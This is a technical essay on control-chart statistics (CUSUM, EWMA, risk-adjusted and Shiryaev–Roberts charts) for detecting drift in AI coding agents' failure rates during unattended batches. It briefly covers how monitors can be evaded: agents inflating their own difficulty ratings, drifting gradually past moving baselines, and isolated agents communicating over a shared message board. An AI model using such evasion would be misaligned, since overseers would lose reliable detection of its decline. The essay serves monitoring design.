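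For a chart that tracks the spread of a measurement, *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends a baseline of at least 100 groups of observations. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) gives the same figure for a chart meant for short production runs. With only 25 groups, a chart designed to average 30 inspections before a false alarm averaged anywhere from about 24 to 31. Both papers simulated groups of five, so 100 groups means 500 measurements. That is a modest baseline for agent runs, because a pass or fail carries less information than a measurement. A team with a smaller baseline can widen its limits to compensate, but will then detect real drift later.

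*CUSUM ARL* (2019) takes the dissenting view that a self-starting chart completely solves the estimation problem. Such a chart has no separate phase 1 beyond a short warm-up, because it compares each observation with the ones before it and refines its estimate as it goes. The argument is that if every chart starts with fresh warm-up data, some will give too many false alarms and others too few, but the average over many charts will match the promised rate. This is a fair argument for a team that gathers a new baseline before every batch. It doesn't help a team that measures once and uses the result for three months, because the same error then applies every night. A self-starting chart also has little data to compare with at the beginning of a batch, so it can treat early drift as normal.

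### When the tasks change and the agents don't

A baseline built from many healthy runs is still wrong if those runs did different tasks from the batch being judged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help. Between 1 August and 18 October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

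Take a batch with equal numbers of these two kinds of task. Its overall success rate is 52%. If the mix changes to 20% monitoring and 80% serving code, the rate becomes

0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 35.8%.

The failure rate has gone from 48% to 64% without any drift.

A change in the task mix can also make agents look better than they are. OpenAI also estimated that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. If a team had only the two kinds of task above, its success rate could rise from 25% to 46% with no improvement in its agents if monitoring went from none of the work to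 39% of it.

Shuffling the queue is still the easiest way to keep the mix steady within a batch. Where some tasks depend on others, a team can shuffle the ones that are ready to start. But shuffling doesn't make the batch's mix match the baseline's. If the baseline came from an even mix and tonight's batch is 20/80, the failure rate in a shuffled queue will be 64% from the first block to the last, against a baseline of 48%.

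The team could recalculate the expected failure rate for tonight's mix of tasks. This works when the tasks fall into a few clear kinds and arrive in random order. A more general method is to give each task its own expected failure rate and compare its result with that rate.

### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

Hospitals needed this method because some surgeons operate on sicker patients than others. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, developed it with records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. They used the 2,218 operations from 1992 and 1993 as a baseline to predict each later patient's chance of dying within 30 days. The predictions were based on a standard score that combined age, diabetes, heart function and other factors known before surgery, and they ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

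The chart is a CUSUM, which adds up a score for each result and resets at zero when the evidence favours the baseline. To set the scores, the user first decides how large a change the chart should detect and expresses it as an odds ratio. The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. In the standing example they go from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 when drift begins, so the odds ratio R is 2.67. If a task has expected failure probability p, the scores are

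failure: W = ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

success: W = ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. (The paper also has a more general version for a baseline that is itself out of date.)

Each score is the natural logarithm of the result's probability after drift divided by its probability before. For a task with a 5% expected failure rate, multiplying the odds of failure by 2.67 raises the probability to 12.3%. A failure is therefore 2.46 times as likely after drift and scores ln 2.46, or 0.90. For a task with a 75% expected failure rate, the probability rises only to 88.9%, so a failure is 1.19 times as likely and scores 0.17.

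| Expected failure rate | Rate after drift | Score for a failure | Score for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | +0.90 | −0.08 |
| 20% | 40% | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| 75% | 89% | +0.17 | −0.81 |

So a failure on an easy task counts about five times as much as a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard task is strong evidence that the agents are still working normally.

In the batch with OpenAI's success rates, an unadjusted chart scores every task at the old overall failure rate of 48%. While the mix is even, its average score is −0.12 per run, so it stays near zero. After the mix changes to 20/80, the average rises to +0.04, and the chart climbs until it gives an alarm even though nothing is wrong. With adjusted scores, the average on the new mix is −0.08, so the chart stays near zero but can still respond to a real trend.

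Steiner and colleagues found two such false trends in their data. The death rate among patients of trainee surgeons was 2.5%, and around March 1995 an unadjusted chart signalled that the trainees were doing better than their peers. An experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled a rise in deaths just before the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment, because the trainees had been getting simpler cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones.

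Charting the actual number of failures minus the expected number is easier to explain than the score-based chart, but it detects problems more slowly. When Steiner and colleagues set both charts to give one false alarm per 9,600 patients on average, the score-based chart took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and the chart of differences took 485. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, also favoured the score-based chart after comparing it in simulations with a display that hospitals commonly use to follow results case by case.

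Agents have no standard risk score, so a team has to build one, perhaps from the kind of task, the repository, the number of files involved and an estimate of how long a person would need. This makes the baseline harder to estimate, because 500 past runs spread evenly over ten kinds of task leave only 50 for each, which gives the wide interval described at the start of this section. A regression model that shares information between kinds of task needs less data, as the surgical model did. Steiner and colleagues tested how much the remaining error mattered by redrawing their 2,218 baseline patients at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the charts 1,000 times. The trainees' chart stayed inside its limits even at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed the upper limit at the 95th, so the result for that surgeon was less certain. A team can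 run this check on its own records in a few minutes.

The expected failure rate has to come from information that existed before the run. Diff size is unsuitable because drift may change it. The agents also shouldn't rate the difficulty of their own tasks. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon who has a say in the risk estimate can, even unwittingly, inflate it so far that the results always look better than predicted. Ratings from a weaker model that marked every task as hard would mask its decline in the same way. When a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record instead of the trainee's. To avoid this distortion, a batch that hands stuck tasks to a second agent needs to count the failure against the agent that started the task.

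The formula also assumes that drift multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor on every task, which may not be true. A switch to a weaker model could make hard tasks fail much more often without affecting easy ones, and each failure on a hard task adds only 0.17 to the chart. A separate chart for hard tasks would show this more clearly, but it would add false stops of its own.

### Runs that fail together

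The standing example has so far assumed that runs fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Runs in a real batch share too much for that assumption to hold. When one agent breaks a function in a common repository, every later task that uses the function may fail. When a model service slows down, all the runs in progress can time out at once. Agents can also pass mistakes to each other in messages, even where nobody intended them to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the August report from METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had used a shared message board.

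Dependence between runs causes false stops by bunching failures together without changing how many there are. Suppose the agents haven't changed and the overall failure rate is still 20%, but in one block out of twenty a brief service fault raises the rate to 60% before the service recovers by itself. In the other blocks, the rate is 17.9%. The rule that halts at ten failures in a block now has a 60% chance of a false stop, up from 5% when runs were independent.

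Raising the limit to twelve failures per block still leaves a 45% chance of a false stop, and it increases the average delay in detecting real drift to about 350 runs. It is better to recognise the fault from its error messages, leave the affected runs off the chart and retry those tasks, because fifteen runs ruined by the same fault are evidence of only one event. Some shared causes can't be recognised from error messages. For these, the limits should be based on how much past blocks varied, since a formula that assumes independence will make them too tight.

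Bunching also weakens the baseline. If n runs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. In the example with service faults, m is 20 and ρ is about 0.053, so 500 baseline runs are worth only 250. They are worth less still if they all come from one night, because the team hasn't seen how much one night differs from another. A baseline should also have as many agents working in parallel as the batch will have. Fifty runs made one after another on a quiet afternoon won't show what happens when 200 agents compete for the same service.

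### Fixed and moving baselines

Normal behaviour can change for good reasons. Agents that share a rulebook should improve during the night, and a baseline from last month may come from a model nobody uses any more. One response is to keep re-estimating the baseline from recent runs.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both approaches in a simulation. Five agents, each a small language model with a memory of questions and answers, questioned one another over many rounds. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep learning. Agents that couldn't replace old answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. The researchers compared the agents' answers between rounds, reduced the group's state to a single number per round, and plotted it on a chart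 with limits at two and three standard deviations from the baseline average.

The fixed baseline used rounds 100 to 300. Afterwards the group moved steadily away from it, and the chart raised repeated alarms even though the agents were only keeping up with the changing answers. The moving baseline used the latest 200 rounds, so its limits followed the group, which stayed mostly inside them.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving a wrong stock answer at round 400, with a probability that rose to 75%. The chart with the moving baseline clearly detected the change when the rise took 10 rounds. When it took 800 rounds, the chart's limits drifted with the group and it mostly gave no alarm, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and then leveled off.

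They repeated the comparison 100 times each with no fault, with a rise over 100 rounds and with a rise over 800. The slow rise caused fewer alarms than the fast one at every setting, and with limits at five standard deviations it was almost impossible to tell from no fault. To save money, they replaced the language model in these repetitions with a simple function that looks up stored answers. The function behaved much like the model in a side-by-side comparison, but most of the evidence comes from simulated agents that answer questions from a database and don't write code or use tools. The number on the chart was also calculated from all rounds at once, including later ones, which a live monitor couldn't do.

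The mechanism is general, however. In the standing example, suppose the failure rate jumps from 20% to 40% and the baseline is the average of the last 200 runs. The gap between the current rate and the baseline is 20 points at first, 10 points after 100 runs and zero after 200. From then on, 40% counts as normal. If the rate instead climbs evenly from 20% to 40% over 400 runs, the baseline trails by at most about 5 points. Helm and colleagues point out that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, since it can accumulate only differences from that baseline.

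They describe this as a trade-off between learning and security. Fixed limits flag legitimate change, while moving limits adjust to slow change and so miss it. Their proof covers the kind of moving limits they tested and assumes that healthy observations are independent, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. They conjecture that no monitor can escape the trade-off. Agents trying to evade moving limits could do so by changing their behaviour gradually.

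Hospital statisticians faced this problem much earlier. In *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998), Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns adjusted each heart patient's predicted risk for the hospital's recent results. Steiner and colleagues objected that such updating can hide small, gradual changes, though it helps when the first estimate is poor. They kept their baseline fixed and ran a second chart to detect improvement. When that chart signals, someone re-estimates the failure rate, because a chart set for the old, higher rate would be slow to detect a later rise from the new one.

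An unattended batch is short enough to keep one baseline from start to finish, and a team can re-estimate it between batches, after somebody has looked at why the rate moved. (Canary deployments avoid old baselines by running the old version alongside the new one.) Keeping the first baseline as well helps detect slow drift. If the failure rate starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point a week, two successive weekly baselines of 500 runs won't reveal it, because the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points. After ten weeks the rate is 30%, and the difference from the original baseline is nearly four times its standard error.

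## How control charts accumulate evidence

Once a team has a baseline, it can use a control chart to turn a stream of results into one number and compare that number with a limit. Control charts differ mainly in how much weight they give to older results. The Shewhart chart uses only the latest result, the exponentially weighted moving average gives results less weight as they age, and the CUSUM keeps counting older results for as long as the evidence points to drift.

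### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart's chart judges each observation, or each group of observations, alone. It gives an alarm when the value is more than three standard errors from the baseline mean. For the share of failures in a block of n runs, with a baseline failure rate p₀, the upper limit is

p₀ + 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

In the running example, with p₀ = 0.2 and n = 20, the limit is 0.47, or 9.4 failures, so the chart gives an alarm at ten. The earlier rule that halts a batch at ten failures in a block of twenty is therefore a Shewhart chart. Charting single runs this way would never give an alarm, because with n = 1 the limit is 1.4 and no result can exceed 1.

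*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) explains that Shewhart based the choice of three standard errors on an inequality that holds for any distribution. Under this inequality, at most about 11% of points from a stable process fall outside the limits. If the points follow a bell curve, the figure is 0.3%.

The chart is good at catching large, sudden changes and isolated extreme values. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. But it ignores all earlier blocks. If three blocks in a row each have nine failures, the chart gives no alarm, because no single block reached ten. A healthy block has nine or more failures about 1% of the time, so the probability of three in a row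 is about one in a million.

### The exponentially weighted moving average

S. W. Roberts proposed a chart with a longer memory in 1959. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) updates a running average after each result:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

Here xᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, z₀ is the baseline rate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older results lose weight. With λ = 0.05, the latest run has a weight of 5%, the one before it 4.75%, and the last twenty runs together 64%. With λ = 1, only the latest result counts and the EWMA becomes a Shewhart chart.

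After many healthy runs, the standard deviation of z settles at

√(λ/(2 − λ) × p₀(1 − p₀))

which is 0.064 in the standing example. A limit at three standard deviations is then 39%. When drift begins, the average climbs towards 40%, but it takes time. Starting from 20%, its expected value is 28% after ten runs, 33% after twenty and 38% after fifty. In practice chance often pushes it over the limit before its expected value gets there.

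A small λ is better for detecting small, lasting changes, and a larger one is better for bigger changes. The chart's weakness is that a lucky run keeps the average low after it ends. If the average is at 12% when drift begins, it has to climb back to 20% first, so it takes longer to reach the limit. Zwetsloot and colleagues call the EWMA easier to understand than the CUSUM but ad hoc, whereas the CUSUM has some proven optimal properties.

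### From Wald's test to Page's chart

The CUSUM grew out of a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two fixed hypotheses, here a failure rate of 20% and one of 40%, by adding up the same kind of scores as the risk-adjusted chart. When every run has the same expected failure rate, the formulas for those scores become simpler. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, set them out for pass/fail data, where p₁ is the failure rate after drift:

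failure: ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(0.4/0.2) = +0.69

pass: ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29

The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum, in which it takes about 2.4 passes to cancel one failure. In a healthy batch the average score is

0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.29 = −0.09

per run, and after drift it is +0.10, so the sum tends to fall before a change and rise after it.

Wald's test stops when the sum reaches either an upper boundary, where it concludes that the rate is 40%, or a lower one, where it concludes that the rate is 20%. If α is the chance of wrongly concluding 40% and β the chance of wrongly concluding 20%, the boundaries are approximately

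upper: ln((1 − β)/α)

lower: ln(β/(1 − α))

With both error probabilities set at 5%, the upper boundary is +2.94 and the lower boundary is −2.94. Five failures in a row would reach the upper boundary, and eleven passes in a row would reach the lower one.

Ending the test at a lower boundary works for a shipment of parts, which is either acceptable or not. In a batch of agent tasks, we can't infer from eleven healthy runs that run 12 will be healthy too. Removing the lower boundary is no better. After 300 healthy runs the sum would be around −27, and drifted agents would need about 260 runs just to bring it back to zero.

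E. S. Page's solution, published in 1954, was to restart the test whenever it favours the baseline, and to put the lower boundary at zero. If S is the sum and w the score of the latest result, the whole chart is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ), with S₀ = 0

and it gives an alarm when S reaches a limit h. A long healthy period can no longer build up credit that later failures have to use up.

The formula also deals with the unknown change point. Xie and colleagues show that S equals the largest total possible from starting the count at any earlier run and adding up to the present. The reset at zero finds this total automatically, so the controller doesn't have to try every starting point. The run after the last zero is the most likely change point, so a reviewer can start looking there. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the chart as giving equal weight to a random number of the most recent results.

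The same method works for measurements. For the diff sizes described earlier, whose base-10 logarithms have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a doubling raises the mean to 2.1. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the score for a diff with logarithm x is

(2.1 − 1.8)/0.5² × (x − 1.95) = 1.2 × (x − 1.95)

A diff of 63 lines scores −0.18 and one of 1,000 lines scores +1.26. To catch shrinking diffs as well, a team needs a second CUSUM that runs in the other direction.

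### Twenty runs by hand

In the sequence below, two of the first ten runs fail, which matches the baseline rate. Drift begins at run 11, and four of the next ten fail. Each failure adds 0.69 to a running sum and each pass subtracts 0.29, but the sum cannot go below zero.

| Run | Result | Sum | Run | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0 | 11 | Fail | 0.69 |
| 2 | Pass | 0 | 12 | Pass | 0.40 |
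| 3 | Fail | 0.69 | 13 | Fail | 1.09 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.40 | 14 | Fail | 1.78 |
| 5 | Pass | 0.11 | 15 | Pass | 1.49 |
| 6 | Pass | 0 | 16 | Pass | 1.20 |
| 7 | Fail | 0.69 | 17 | Pass | 0.91 |
| 8 | Pass | 0.40 | 18 | Fail | 1.60 |
| 9 | Pass | 0.11 | 19 | Pass | 1.31 |
| 10 | Pass | 0 | 20 | Pass | 1.02 |

At run 6 the sum would be 0.11 − 0.29 = −0.18, so it resets to zero. It resets again at run 10 and stays above zero after that, which correctly puts the most likely change point at run 11. Without the resets, the sum would have been −0.94 after run 10 and only 0.08 after run 20.

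Ten results are too few for any chart to reveal a doubled failure rate. Ten runs of drift have raised the sum by about 1, far short of the limit of about 6.2 that gives a 5% chance of a false stop over 400 runs. A breaker that trips after three failures in a row would not have halted the batch either, because the drifted runs never produced more than two in a row.

### Why blocks add delay

Many teams would more naturally count failures in blocks of 20 or 50 runs. The table compares two Shewhart charts that do this with the CUSUM in the standing example. Each chart has about a 5% chance of stopping a healthy batch of 400. The delays assume that the CUSUM is at zero when drift begins and that drift begins at the start of a block, which favors the Shewhart charts.

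| Chart | Gives an alarm at | Average delay if 40% of runs fail | Delay if every run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 20 | 10 failures in a block | 82 runs | 20 runs |
| Blocks of 50 | 18 failures in a block | 66 runs | 50 runs |
| CUSUM | A sum of 6.2 | 54 runs | 9 runs |

Blocks cause delay in two ways. The chart can't signal until a block ends, even when the answer is already obvious, and it carries no evidence over to the next block. Larger blocks discard evidence less often but make the wait longer. If drift begins in the middle of a block, healthy runs from before the change also dilute the evidence.

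Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that a CUSUM on individual pass/fail results detects a change substantially faster than a Shewhart chart on blocks. Mousavi and Reynolds later compared the two charts for a process with a 1% defect rate and slightly correlated results. A Shewhart chart with blocks of 100 took an average of 1,679 items to detect a rise to 2%, and a CUSUM took 848. For a rise to 50%, the averages were 57 and 10.

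They also tried raising the alarm as soon as a block reached the limit, without waiting for its last item. For a rise to 50%, this cut the delay from 57 items to 9.5, slightly better than the CUSUM, but it barely helped with a rise to 2%. A team that prefers blocks should do this, since it takes almost no extra effort. In the standing example, it would reduce the delay in detecting a total failure from 20 runs to 10 for the smaller blocks and from 50 to 18 for the larger ones.

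Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM or an EWMA, because the Shewhart chart is better at catching large changes and outliers. That advice is more useful for diff sizes, where one run can be extreme, than for passes and failures. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000) found, to its authors' surprise, that CUSUMs beat the Shewhart chart for pass/fail data even when the change was large.

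Grouping still makes sense when results arrive in groups anyway, for instance because an expensive test suite runs only after every tenth task. A team can then add up the ten scores and update the CUSUM once. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* found little difference between grouped and individual CUSUMs for small and moderate changes, although individual results were better for large ones. It recommends fairly small groups.

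Grouping also helps when neighbouring runs tend to fail together, because combining them removes some of the correlation, though Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that too much grouping loses information. Mousavi and Reynolds show that a CUSUM that doesn't account for correlation can raise false alarms far more often. In one chart, a correlation of only 0.05 between successive items cut the average time between false alarms from about 29,200 items to 18,500, and a correlation of 0.2 cut it to about 7,000.

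Their remedy keeps the individual results but makes each score depend on the previous result. In the standing example with a correlation of 0.2, a failure after a pass still scores +0.69, but a failure after a failure scores only +0.37, because such pairs are fairly common in a healthy batch too. A pass scores −0.29 after a failure and −0.21 after a pass. This scoring suits faults that carry over from one run to the next better than it suits an outage that spoils many runs at once.

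### When drift is smaller or larger than expected

The scores require a failure rate after drift, and nobody knows that rate in advance. If the true rate is p, the average score on a chart designed for a rise from 20% to 40% is

0.98p − 0.29

which is zero at a failure rate of about 29%. Above that rate the sum tends to rise. Below it the sum keeps falling back to zero even though the agents have got worse, and any alarm depends on an unlucky streak.

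The table compares this chart with one designed to detect a rise to 30%, whose limit is set to give the same 5% chance of a false stop. The delays are approximate averages.

| True failure rate after drift | Average score, chart designed for 40% | Delay, chart designed for 40% | Delay, chart designed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.04 | Longer than the batch | Longer than the batch |
| 30% | +0.01 | 190 runs | 155 runs |
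| 40% | +0.10 | 54 runs | 61 runs |
| 60% | +0.30 | 21 runs | 27 runs |
| 100% | +0.69 | 9 runs | 13 runs |

A wrong guess does little harm in either direction. Designing for 30% saves about 35 runs if the rate is 30% and adds four to seven if it is higher. Mousavi and Reynolds found the same pattern for rises from a 1% defect rate. A chart designed for a rise to 2.5% took 2,351 items on average to detect a rise to 1.5%, while a chart designed for a rise to 4% took 3,155. For a rise to 10%, the first chart took 58 items and the second took 51.

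Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a CUSUM should be designed for the smallest change that is important to detect quickly, and that it isn't meant to detect changes of every size efficiently. For a batch, that change is the smallest rise in failures worth halting the work for. If a rise to 25% does little harm, the team can leave detecting it to the comparison between batches, which has more runs.

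A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart estimates the new failure rate from the data. It treats each recent run as a possible change point, finds the rate that best fits the results since then, and compares that rate with the baseline. *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring a Proportion* (2011) reports better overall performance than competing charts when every item is inspected, especially for small changes. The chart needs an upper limit on the estimated rate, because otherwise its statistic can be undefined. Its calculations are harder to check by hand and take more computation, though the extra computation hardly matters for 400 runs.

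### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

The CUSUM picks the single starting point that makes the evidence for drift look strongest. Its main alternative, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, adds up the evidence from all possible starting points. It uses the probability ratios themselves, without logarithms:

Rᵢ = (1 + Rᵢ₋₁) × Λᵢ, with R₀ = 0

Λ is the probability of the latest result after drift divided by its probability before drift. In the standing example, Λ is 2 for a failure and 0.75 for a pass. For the first three runs of the worked sequence (pass, pass, fail), R is 0.75, then 1.31, then 4.63.

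In a healthy batch the average of R after n runs is exactly n. As a result, an alarm limit of A guarantees an average of at least A runs between false alarms, whatever the two distributions are (Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov, 2015, *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification*). A CUSUM limit does not translate as directly into a number of runs, and *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that the two charts need quite different limits for the same rate of false alarms.

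Each chart is optimal by a different standard. A slightly modified version of Page's CUSUM gives the shortest delay in the worst case, when the results before the change leave the chart in the least helpful position. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic gives the shortest average delay when a change comes long after monitoring began and someone restarts the chart after every false alarm. Those conditions fit a security monitor that runs for years better than a batch that halts once in the night. This optimality also depends on guessing the change correctly. Du and colleagues found that a wrong guess does more damage when the change is faint and when the limit allows few false alarms. For a batch of a few hundred tasks, the CUSUM is the easier choice because anyone can follow it in a log and see where the latest rise began.

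### Updating the sum when runs finish out of order

These formulas assume that results arrive one at a time in a fixed order. When agents work in parallel, the order in which they finish can depend on whether they pass or fail. Suppose 50 agents start together and ten of them fail, exactly as the baseline predicts. If the failures are agents that gave up early, the first ten results are all failures, and the sum reaches 6.9, which is above the limit of 6.2 and stops a healthy batch. Slow failures cause the same problem. If failing runs keep retrying until they time out, the forty passes arrive first and hold the sum at zero, and then the ten failures arrive in a row.

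The distortion is worst at the start, when all the agents begin at once. It lessens as quick and slow runs from different launches mix, but it returns when a batch restarts after a pause.

The solution is to number runs when they start and chart them in that order, so that the values on the chart don't depend on which run finishes first. Each result is held until every earlier run has one. Every run also needs the same deadline, or one hung agent could block the chart all night. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a similar chart for hospitals, a pass/fail CUSUM that numbers a hospital's patients and records whether each had a bad outcome within a fixed number of days. An agent run that reaches its deadline counts as a failure, and the baseline must count it the same way.

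Waiting for outcomes delays a chart's signal. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) compared charts on records of patients with implants. The pass/fail CUSUM was about a year behind charts that used the exact time of each failure, because it recorded only whether an implant had failed within one year. In the standing example, a hung run with a one-hour deadline would hold back about fifty later results.

A batch controller can avoid much of this delay by looking ahead. It copies the sum and updates the copy with the runs still waiting, counting every unfinished one as a pass. Replacing a pass with a failure can never lower a CUSUM, so if the copy reaches the limit, the real sum will too, and halting early creates no extra false stops.

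```
before the batch:
    fix the scores, the limit h and the deadline
    S = 0
    next = 1

when a run starts:
    give it the next number in sequence

when run k finishes or reaches its deadline:
    result[k] = pass or fail      (deadline reached = fail)

    while result[next] is known:
        S = max(0, S + score of result[next])
        if S >= h: halt the batch
        next = next + 1

    T = S
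    for each run j from next to the latest one started:
        if result[j] is known: T = max(0, T + score of result[j])
        otherwise:             T = max(0, T + score of a pass)
        if T >= h: halt the batch
```

With risk-adjusted scores, each run has its own pair of values, and the controller has to store them before the run starts. The controller should also save S and the results to disk so that a crash doesn't reset the chart. If a task gets a second attempt, the first result stays in its place.

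Ordering runs by start time gives a clean change point when the cause affects only new runs, such as a switch to another model at launch. A fault in the test environment also affects every run in progress. With 50 agents, up to 50 runs that started before the fault may fail because of it, so the change point can appear up to 50 runs too early.

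## False stops against detection delay

A control chart's limit sets the balance between false stops and detection delay. To choose a limit, a team needs to know how much each reduction in false stops lengthens the delay, and how much harm a false stop or a late detection does.

### Two average run lengths

The average run length (ARL) measures both false stops and detection delay. The healthy ARL is the mean number of runs before an alarm when the agents never drift. Every alarm is then false, so this number should be large. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate, so a chart with a healthy ARL of 4,000 that is restarted after each alarm gives one false alarm per 4,000 runs on average. The drifted ARL is the mean number of runs before an alarm when drift is present from the first run, and it should be small.

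For the CUSUM, the drifted ARL is the worst-case average delay, so it is the right number to use even though drift usually begins after the first run. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain why in *Quickest Change Detection*. The sum starts at zero and can't go lower, so it has the furthest to climb when drift begins at the first run. If drift begins at run 200, the sum is at zero or above, and the average delay is the same or shorter. A team can therefore estimate the worst case by simulating drift from the first run, without trying every change point.

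### The chance of a false stop in a finite batch

An ARL describes a chart that could run forever, but a batch has an end. If a batch has N runs, the chance of a false stop is approximately

1 − exp(−N/ARL)

where ARL is the healthy one. The formula rests on a result that Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved for a class of charts that includes the CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. When the limit is high, the time to a false alarm follows an exponential distribution almost exactly. A healthy chart keeps falling back and starting over, and each new climb has the same small chance of reaching the limit. A false alarm is therefore about as likely in the next ten runs at run 300 as at run 50.

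A healthy ARL equal to the length of the batch is far too short. A chart with an ARL of 400 halts 63% of healthy batches of 400. Reducing that to 5% requires an ARL of about 7,800, nearly twenty times the length of the batch.

Some software sets the limit from the probability of a false alarm instead of the ARL. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* shows how a hospital with one operation a day can choose a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year, and the program then finds the limit by simulation. The same approach works for a batch and doesn't depend on the exponential formula.

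*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) gives rules that also control the chance of a false alarm before the end of the sequence, but don't use its length. These rules have to raise the limit as the runs go by, because any fixed limit will eventually produce a false alarm. For a 5% allowance, their CUSUM limit would reach at least 11.8 by run 400. In the standing example, a fixed limit of 6.2 is enough, so knowing the length of the batch allows a much lower limit.

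### Failures in a row

Many of the breakers described at the start count consecutive failures. Their ARL has an exact formula. If each run fails with probability p, the mean number of runs before k failures in a row is

ARL = (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ)

For the rule that stops after three failures in a row, a 20% failure rate gives 0.992/(0.8 × 0.008) = 155. The table shows the formula's results for the standing example, along with a CUSUM that has the same healthy ARL as the five-in-a-row rule.

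| Rule | Healthy ARL | Chance of halting a healthy batch of 400 | Average delay if 40% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in a row | 155 | 92% | 24 runs |
| 4 failures in a row | 780 | 40% | 63 runs |
| 5 failures in a row | 3,905 | 10% | 161 runs |
| 6 failures in a row | 19,530 | 2% | 405 runs |
| CUSUM, limit about 5.5 | 3,905 | 10% | 47 runs |

Stopping after three failures in a row, a popular default, would halt 93% of healthy batches. The exponential formula gives 92%, so it is accurate even at this short average run length (ARL). If only 2% of runs normally failed, the same rule would falsely stop 0.3% of batches, and at a normal failure rate of 30% it would falsely stop nearly all of them.

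The five-in-a-row rule has a tolerable false-stop rate but takes more than three times as long as the CUSUM, on average, to detect drift. A single pass resets the count, so four failures, a pass and four more failures don't trigger the rule, although eight failures in nine runs is overwhelming evidence of drift. The rule can also miss drift altogether, which the average delay doesn't show. If drift begins at run 200, about 29% of batches will finish before the rule triggers, compared with under 1% for the CUSUM.

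Huang and Veeravalli expose such misses by measuring "latency", the delay that a rule exceeds only with some small, chosen probability. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) instead maximizes the chance of an alarm within a fixed window after the change. It derives the optimal rule for a window of two observations, but a batch can usually wait for a few dozen.

Counting failures in a row has one small advantage. If every run starts to fail, the five-in-a-row rule gives an alarm after five runs, while the CUSUM takes eight.

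### The shortest possible delay

No rule is fastest for every change point. For example, a rule that always halts at run 200 has no delay if drift begins there. Finding the best rule therefore requires a way to combine the delays for different change points, and statisticians have mainly done this in two ways.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured a rule by its average delay for the worst change point, after the worst possible sequence of results before it. He proved that the CUSUM is nearly optimal by this measure when false alarms are rare. As the healthy ARL grows, the ratio between the CUSUM's delay and the shortest possible delay approaches 1. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal at any healthy ARL, meaning that no rule with the same ARL has a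 shorter worst-case delay.

*Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) uses a milder measure of delay. It still takes the worst change point, but it averages over the results before the change, given that no false alarm has occurred. Pollak found that the delay of a Shiryaev–Roberts chart with a random starting value exceeds the shortest possible delay by an amount that shrinks to zero as the healthy ARL grows.

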